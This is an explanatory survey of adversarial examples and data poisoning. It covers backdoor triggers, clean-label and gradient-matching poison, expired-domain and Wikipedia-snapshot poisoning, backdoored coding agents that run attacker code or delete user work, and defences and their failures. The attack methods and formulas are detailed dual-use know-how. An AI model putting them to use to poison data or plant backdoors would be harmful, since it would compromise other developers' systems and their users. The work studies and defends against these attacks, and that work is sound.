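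Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on 8,612 American road photographs. It classified over 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs, whether the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Some triggers were easier to detect than others. The network with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for an unpoisoned network, and an owner who tested each class separately might have noticed the difference.

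### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training pictures would see stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assumed instead that a reliable expert labels every picture, and that the attacker can only supply pictures, for instance by leaving them on the web for a data-collection program to find. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish, x̂, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and looks for the poison picture

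p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer turns them into class scores. The left term pulls the picture's features towards those of the fish, the right term keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. The resulting picture looks like a dog to a person but has features similar to the fish's, which is why Shafahi and colleagues call the method a feature collision.

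The expert correctly labels the picture "dog", but its representation at the final layer lies among those of the fish. Training shifts the layer's boundary to put the picture on the dog side, and the real fish photograph whose representation is next to it ends up on that side too.

Feature collision avoids the two-level problem by assuming that f will not change much when the victim trains. The attacker can then make the poison on a network with fixed weights, which takes about as much computation as making an adversarial example. The assumption is right for transfer learning, a common practice in which a developer downloads a trained network, freezes most of it and retrains only the last layer or layers for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the final layer of Inception v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poison picture. They repeated this for 1,099 targets,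 and the attack worked every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The paper warns that the attack may not succeed every time in other settings. Here the final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so training could always find weights that fit the poison too.

When the victim retrains all the layers, f does change. In tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, the early layers learned to distinguish the poison picture from the target, the poison picture's features moved back among those of its own class, and the attack failed. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poison pictures from 50 different originals and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. With these pictures, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.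 Attacks on airplanes succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% of the time for the airplanes that the network classified with the least confidence. Fifty pictures are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set, but the network was easier to poison than most. It started from weights trained on clean data, and its accuracy before poisoning was only 74.5%.

Geiping and colleagues wanted poison that would work on a network trained from random weights. They started from the crudest possible attack, which is to put the target picture itself into the training set with the wrong label. Whenever that picture came up, its gradient would move the weights towards the wrong answer. A human checker would remove such a picture. But the weights respond only to the gradient, so other pictures with correct labels will do the same job if their gradients point in the same direction. The attacker therefore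 minimises

B(Δ) = 1 − cos( ∇L(F(x̂, Θ), t), Σ ∇L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, Θ), zᵢ) )

where both gradients are with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over the poisoned pictures only. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it is positive, a small training step that lowers the loss on the poisoned pictures also lowers the loss for the attacker's wrong answer.

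The attack, called gradient matching, needs one network trained on clean data, whose weights Θ stay fixed throughout:

1. Choose some training pictures of the class that the attacker wants the target to be mistaken for, and add random noise within the budget.
2. Shift, crop or mirror each picture at random, because the victim will probably do so during training.
3. Compute B and change the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
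4. Bring any pixel value that has left the budget back inside it, and repeat from step 2.

The procedure is much like PGD with a different loss. Geiping and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the set of pictures with the lowest B. It takes about as much computation as one pass through the training set, compared with thousands of passes for MetaPoison.

Geiping and colleagues poisoned a network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, which they say no earlier targeted attack had done. They altered about 1,280 pictures, or 0.1% of the dataset, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. In one example, altered photographs of Labradors made the trained network misclassify a photograph of an otter. Their attacker knows the network's design but not its starting weights. They illustrate the danger with a luggage scanner that passes one particular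 bag as safe. That would be harder than making a network misclassify a single fixed picture, because the scanner would take a new picture of the bag.

### How the poison gets in

All these experiments begin with poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could put it there without breaking into anything.

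One way to poison a training set is to buy expired web domains. Datasets of hundreds of millions of pictures are too large, and legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets it.

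Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which were for sale, then ranked those by the number of pictures per dollar. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned pictures. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures in each dataset, and generally a larger share of older datasets, where more domains have lapsed. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. Earlier experiments had found 0.01% to be enough for some attacks, though in those experiments the attacker could also change the captions. The prices date from 2022, and six of the ten datasets have since added a way to check whether a picture has changed.

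The other method works on Wikipedia, where anyone can make an edit for free but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole site rather than on the live pages. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a given article and make the edit just before. Even if a volunteer then removes the edit from the live page, it stays in the snapshot. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for training language models. Reaching this upper limit would take a very large number of well-timed edits.

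Other routes depend on how developers share the work of training. A contractor hired to train a network, as in the BadNets scenario, can poison it directly. In federated learning, many phones or hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. This protects privacy but prevents the server's owner from inspecting the data. A dishonest participant can train on poisoned data or make up the changes. If the server averages 100 contributions of equal weight, a participant can multiply a malicious change by 100 to offset the averaging and add the full change to the shared model, unless the server limits the size of each contribution.

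Developers also build on datasets and trained models that strangers publish. A backdoor in a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, can survive further training by whoever downloads it. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network built from an original without a backdoor. When the signs had the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Gu and colleagues then found the neurons that fired only for the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before passing the network on. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered it on clean signs, to 68.3%.

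A backdoor does more damage in an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that attackers can easily plant backdoors in agents through the process developers use to improve them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

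*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested the checkpoint route on two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker fine-tunes a model, training it further on a small specialised dataset, and publishes it for use in coding agents. When the agent reads a file or web page that contains the trigger, it deletes the user's work, starts leaking the user's commands, or gives the attacker access to the machine. The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have put users off, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired much of the damage and left the backdoor in place. The smaller model then ran the attacker's command in 96.2% of trials with the trigger. It scored higher than the original model on one of two programming benchmarks and slightly lower on the other.

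An attacker who controls a model checkpoint can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent model. Inspecting the training data would not reveal such a backdoor.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or the share?

If an attacker has to poison a certain share of the training set, large models are fairly safe from outsiders, because even 0.1% of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text. If a certain number of examples is enough, larger training sets give no protection and make it easier to slip poisoned examples in. There were early signs that a small number could be enough. Shafahi and colleagues mention a 2017 attack on face recognition by Chen and colleagues that needed only about 50 poisoned examples.

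Souly and colleagues tested this directly in October 2025 by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The team wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

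The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked about equally well on every size of model with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Because a larger model might learn faster from few examples, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The amount of clean text again made little difference.

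They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The yellow-square calculation suggests why, since clean text without the trigger would do little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. In another test, though, a model that had learned to switch from English to German at a trigger gradually stopped switching as it was trained further on clean text.

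Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive. It was meant to make a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, first through imitation of good examples, then training on human preferences, and finally reinforcement learning.

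They compared two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur on the computers of a company with that name. The table gives the percentage of test requests for which the finished agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | File path containing "anthropic" | Rare punctuation |
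|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Thirty-two tries is a generous allowance, since an agent that ran the command on 8% of tries for every request would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the allowance by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

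The file path is also the more worrying trigger because the victim supplies it in an ordinary request, so the attacker needs access only to the training data. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

The wording of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% in the table, while the imitation conversations produced only 3.2%. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no unusual format to search for.

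These results required far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents at their lowest rate, 0.0005%, which implies about 500,000 at 0.1%. With 2,500 documents and the rare-punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% at the full 0.1% rate. Each figure comes from a single training run.

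Syros and colleagues also needed more than 250 poisoned examples to attack coding agents. They fine-tuned the agents on about 2,400 clean examples. Adding roughly 240 poisoned ones produced no successful attacks on unfamiliar projects, but with about 1,200 the attack succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. Both teams changed the number and share of poisoned examples together, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the number fixed while adding clean data. The two teams' results therefore show that training a model to run a command takes more poisoned examples than training it to write gibberish, but not whether the number needed grows with the training set.

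## How well can adversarial examples be defended against?

No known defence stops all adversarial examples. The most dependable defence, adversarial training, has produced networks that correctly classify about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images under attack when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. These networks are less accurate on ordinary images and take far more computation to train. Many other defences failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them.

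### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it is still learning and train it on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over Θ of Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, Θ), zᵢ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the loss is measured on attacked images. If training could bring this total close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network on any training image, whatever method the attacker used. The training program works towards this goal one batch at a time:

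1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the attacker's best change to each image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a deep network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

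Each PGD step needs one forward and backward pass through the network, and so does each weight update. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, which makes eight passes per batch, so training takes about eight times as long as it would without the attack. The network also has to be larger, because it must assign the same class to every image within the budget around each training image, and this requires a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned nothing and put every image in the same class.

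Training with the one-step FGSM instead of PGD would save most of the computation. But at large perturbation budgets, networks trained with FGSM learned to handle only the narrow set of changes FGSM makes and had no resistance to PGD.

### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. The third searches for the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

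The table shows the best CIFAR-10 entries from each publication year, as of April 2026, for L∞ perturbations with ε = 8/255. Where a later attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the table gives the lower figure.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best of 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
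| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Three entries designed for faster training score 43% to 45%, about the same as the 2018 network, so the eightfold increase in training time can be reduced. The record holder's developers instead used a very large network and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. No entry on the list is newer than 2024, but that may be because researchers have stopped submitting results, not because defenses have stopped improving.

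Networks are less robust when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes instead of 10, the best network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

The record network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In it, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training by measuring how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. The trend levels off near 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8/255 can apparently turn a blurry cat into something that people would not call a cat, so a network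 that disagrees with the original label has not made a mistake. If the estimate is right, about 16 of the 26 percentage points between the record and a perfect score are real failures, and the other 10 come from images whose original labels no longer fit.

### What it costs in ordinary accuracy

The earlier linear classifier example also shows why robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose a certain pixel in stop-sign pictures is, on average, brighter than the classifier's neutral value by m. Giving that pixel a weight w raises the average stop-sign score by w·m. But an attacker can lower the score by w·ε by changing that pixel, so under attack the weight helps only if m is larger than ε. With ε set to 8/255, adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier to ignore pixels whose average difference is smaller than that. Thousands of these small differences can add up to useful evidence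 on clean images, which the classifier loses by ignoring them.

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 defended networks on RobustBench with several reference points, including the best and median published results on the same dataset, the best result available in the year the defended network appeared, and an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

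| Dataset and budget | Networks | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much defenses reduce accuracy, because many defended networks use older designs that would not have matched that network's accuracy even undefended. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but for 94 of them Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a related one instead.

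The proxy accuracies for CIFAR-100 seem to be wrong. Bunzel reports that one network with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points behind its proxy, which implies that the proxy scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for that proxy on CIFAR-10, while a similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point gap is therefore more believable than the 17.5-point gap, though it is based on only ten networks.

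The averages also include many old networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks is on average 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network, about half the gap for the whole group. Some of the remaining gap looks avoidable. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, has 83.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 8 points more than the most robust network, and its robust accuracy of 41.80% is less than a point lower. But it requires running two networks on every image.

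### Why so many defences failed

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that other researchers found ineffective. A common reason was that the defence disrupted the attacker's gradient without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

A defender might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network, hoping to remove small changes. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD's steps don't change the image. The network would therefore appear almost perfectly robust when tested with PGD.

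When a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 32, raising a pixel's value by 8 has about a one-in-four chance of raising the rounded value by 32. The average increase is therefore 8, the same as without rounding, and the average is what matters when an attacker changes thousands of pixels. The attacker can therefore round the image when computing the network's answer but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence makes random changes to the image instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

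Implausibly high accuracy can reveal gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.7. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same grey square, which no network could classify. The defence had been tested only with FGSM, which had evidently failed to find attacks that were certain to exist.

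*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than before in all but one case, often by more than ten points. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table still includes four published defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because its attacks are fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence being tested. MeanSparse, for example, is an operator inserted into a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its features. Adding it to the record-holding network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a new record. But suppressing small variations flattens the gradient much as rounding does, and when researchers repeated the PGD attacks with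 BPDA, the figure fell to 73.10%. The same thing happened with two other networks.

| Network that MeanSparse was added to | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, best of 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, record holder | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

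In all three cases, the addition made the network slightly less robust. These corrections are small compared with the collapses of 2019 and 2020, because adversarial training still provided most of the robustness.

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is always an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Talluri cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A widely used checklist from 2019 recommends running adaptive attacks as well as standard ones, using different kinds of attacks, and checking that each has run long enough to stop improving.

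### Can AI agents break defences?

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, which is one reason weak defences survived so long. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether language models could design these attacks. They gave an AI agent the paper and code for a defence and asked for a set of images that would defeat the defence.

To build the test, they searched almost all the papers posted on a large preprint server over ten years and chose 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences rewritten as simple course exercises.

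In the final results, from mid-2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences, largely because the real defences required handling messy research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Sonnet.

Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, so the agents might have remembered them. This probably made little difference, since giving an agent the published attack did not improve its results much. An agent's success against a defence in the test also doesn't prove that the defence is worthless, because the team sometimes tested simplified versions or used imperfect settings.

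These agents are more than a year old, and current ones are much better at working with unfamiliar code, so 37% is probably well below what is possible now. In *Claudini* (2026), a related experiment on language models instead of image classifiers, coding agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper recommends such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

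### Guarantees instead of tests

Some researchers have looked for defences with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, can provide such a proof for networks of any size. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

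Suppose the network gives the most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any alteration with an L2 distance below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre.

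The guarantee works because changing the image only shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the noisy copies before and after the attack come from largely overlapping sets of images, so the network's predictions for them can't differ much on average. In the worst case, a shift of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p₂) by the same amount, so the two are equal when r = R.

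With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At that distance, the worst possible attack brings both probabilities to 0.5.

A defender can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius needs more copies or more noise. More copies take more computation every time the classifier is used, and noise with σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 already makes the images hard to recognise.

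An L2 radius of 0.64 is also smaller than it sounds. If the attacker changes all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the radius covers a change of just under 3/255 in each, well below the usual 8/255. Spread the same way over a 224-by-224 colour photograph, it covers less than half of one step on the 255-step scale.

Other methods prove robustness directly for L∞ budgets by calculating how far a change within the budget could move the numbers in each layer. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table gives a provable figure for only one network, a small five-layer one from 2020. It is guaranteed to classify 32.24% of images correctly whatever the attacker does within 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the guarantee is at most 0.4 percentage points below its true robust accuracy. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%, which is lower than the record holder's accuracy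 under attack. Talluri cites a project called SoundnessBench that found bugs in three established programs for checking such proofs.

### Cleaning, detecting and masking

Adversarial training and certification change how the network is trained or used. Some defenders prefer to leave the network unchanged and deal with suspicious inputs before they reach it.

Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes from an image. In the best-known version, the defender adds some noise to the image, then reconstructs a clean version with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Early tests were encouraging, but the researchers had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and tried too few random draws. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors in 2025 and that the apparent robustness collapsed,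 even when the defender purified each image several times and took a majority vote.

A detector is a separate classifier meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about it can add a term for it to the loss and look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. A detector may still catch attackers who don't know about it, but its owner can't rely on that.

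Patches are easier to locate than faint changes spread over a whole image, because the attacker's changes are all in one place. Some defences look for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail and cover them up, though an attacker can respond by designing a plainer patch.

The limited size of a patch also allows a simple guarantee. Suppose a network separately classifies vertical strips of a 32-pixel-wide image, each 4 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. Each of the 32 results counts as one vote for the image's class. A patch 5 pixels wide touches only 8 strips. Even if the attacker moves all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by only 16, so no such patch can overturn a lead above 16. However, the network has to recognise objects from narrow strips, which lowers its clean accuracy.

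### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

Critics object that real attackers don't limit themselves to 8/255. To get a banned picture past a filter, someone can rotate it, recolour it or draw over it, as long as people can still tell what it shows. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on visible changes of this sort, with no limit on size. They overlaid geometric patterns, inserted unrelated objects, added noise and blur, and used artistic versions of the same subjects. The attacks fooled the most robust model 10.3% of the time on average, and larger models generally did better. In a small test using pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest pattern, while most of the models tested alongside them often became much less accurate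 starting with the lightest pattern.

A network trained on some of these patterns resisted new shapes but not new colours. Resistance to one kind of change therefore does not reliably predict resistance to others, and networks trained on small perturbation budgets have the same problem. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

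A related complaint is that worst-case attacks are rare, and that owners should care more about how often random disturbances cause an error. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 trained networks. Adversarial training usually protected against random disturbances better than methods designed for that purpose, with little or no extra computation. Networks trained on random disturbances remained weak against deliberate attacks. But they were more accurate on clean inputs, which could matter more to an owner who doesn't expect to be attacked.

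Researchers who favor small perturbation budgets argue mainly that a change of 8/255 should almost never alter what a picture shows, so everyone can agree on the right answer and laboratories can compare results exactly. They do not claim that these budgets describe real attackers. There is little reason to trust a network on a harder test if it fails one this easy.

This is a good argument for using small budgets to reject weak defences, and tests with them have exposed dozens over the past decade, but it is a much weaker argument for trusting a defence that passes. Covering part of a sign with a sticker and faintly changing every pixel are different attacks, and neither is simply a stronger version of the other, because each allows changes that the other doesn't. A company worried about stickers on stop signs would therefore learn little from a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and would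 have to test its system with stickers.

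## How well can poisoning be defended against?

Defenders can remove much of the poison that known attacks leave in a dataset, and they can weaken many backdoors after training. But nearly every method relies on an assumption about what poison looks like, and attackers who know it have usually found a way to violate it. The main exception is a guarantee based on voting, which holds whatever the poison looks like. On CIFAR-10, however, the guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned images, and the voting greatly reduces accuracy.

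### Before training: checking the data

Some attackers buy an expired web domain and swap the pictures on it. The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's publisher lists a hash next to each web address, and users discard any picture whose hash doesn't match, so they train only on the pictures the publisher saw. This doesn't help if a picture was poisoned before the publisher hashed it, and users also lose harmless pictures that a website has resized. A hash can also confirm that a downloaded model checkpoint is the file its maker released, but it can't rule out that the maker poisoned the model.

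Defenders who can't verify their training data can try to remove examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. One removes examples far from the average of their class, and another removes examples far from their nearest neighbours. The rest remove examples that a trained model fits badly or that vary in unusual directions. All the existing attacks the researchers tried failed against these filters, so they designed three new attacks that evaded them.

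The one-number classifier described earlier shows how this is possible. Adding 20 poisoned points at 20 to 100 clean points at 0 pulled the class average to 3.3. A filter that removes anything more than 10 away from its class average would remove all 20. But the attacker could use 25 points at 11 instead. The average would then be 2.2, so the poisoned points would be only 8.8 away and the filter would keep them. The boundary would still move to 6.1, far enough to flip the target at 6. A nearest-neighbour filter would miss even the original poison, because each point at 20 has 19 others in exactly the same place.

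The new attacks cluster the poisoned examples together and keep them just inside the filter's limits. Adding 3% poison to a set of emails raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, and the same share raised the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 29%. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. A person might also have noticed that the poisoned examples were odd. Still, the results show that poisoned examples can get past an automatic filter and do harm.

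### Using a trained network to find the poison

A small yellow square changes a photograph less than photographs of stop signs already differ from one another, so a filter that compares raw pixels will probably miss it. But a network trained on the poisoned data has learned to respond strongly to the square, which can make the poisoned pictures stand out in its later layers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

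1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the pictures with one label and record each picture's features in a late layer.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the highest scorers.
5. Repeat for every label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a share p of the pictures with one label are poisoned, and their average features lie a distance D from those of the clean pictures. This gap adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the addition is large enough, the direction of greatest variation lies close to that line, with the poisoned pictures far out along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate almost all the poison from the clean data if

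D² ≥ 6σ²/p

where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, D has to be about 11σ, and with 0.1% it has to be about 77σ. They did not try to find the smallest constant that would work, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% of one class, made a network misclassify about 90% of pictures with the trigger. Filtering and retraining brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of a clean network's.

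Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, instead split the pictures with each label into two groups according to their features. In their traffic-sign example, the network gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs, because they have the features of a speed-limit sign, and to poisoned stop signs, because they have the features of a stop sign plus a sticky note. If one group is much smaller than the other, or the two are unusually far apart, the defender suspects poison. To check, the defender retrains the network without the suspicious group and then has it classify that group. If it labels most of those pictures "stop sign", their original labels were false. In the paper's experiments, poisoned pictures almost always ended up in a different group from the clean ones.

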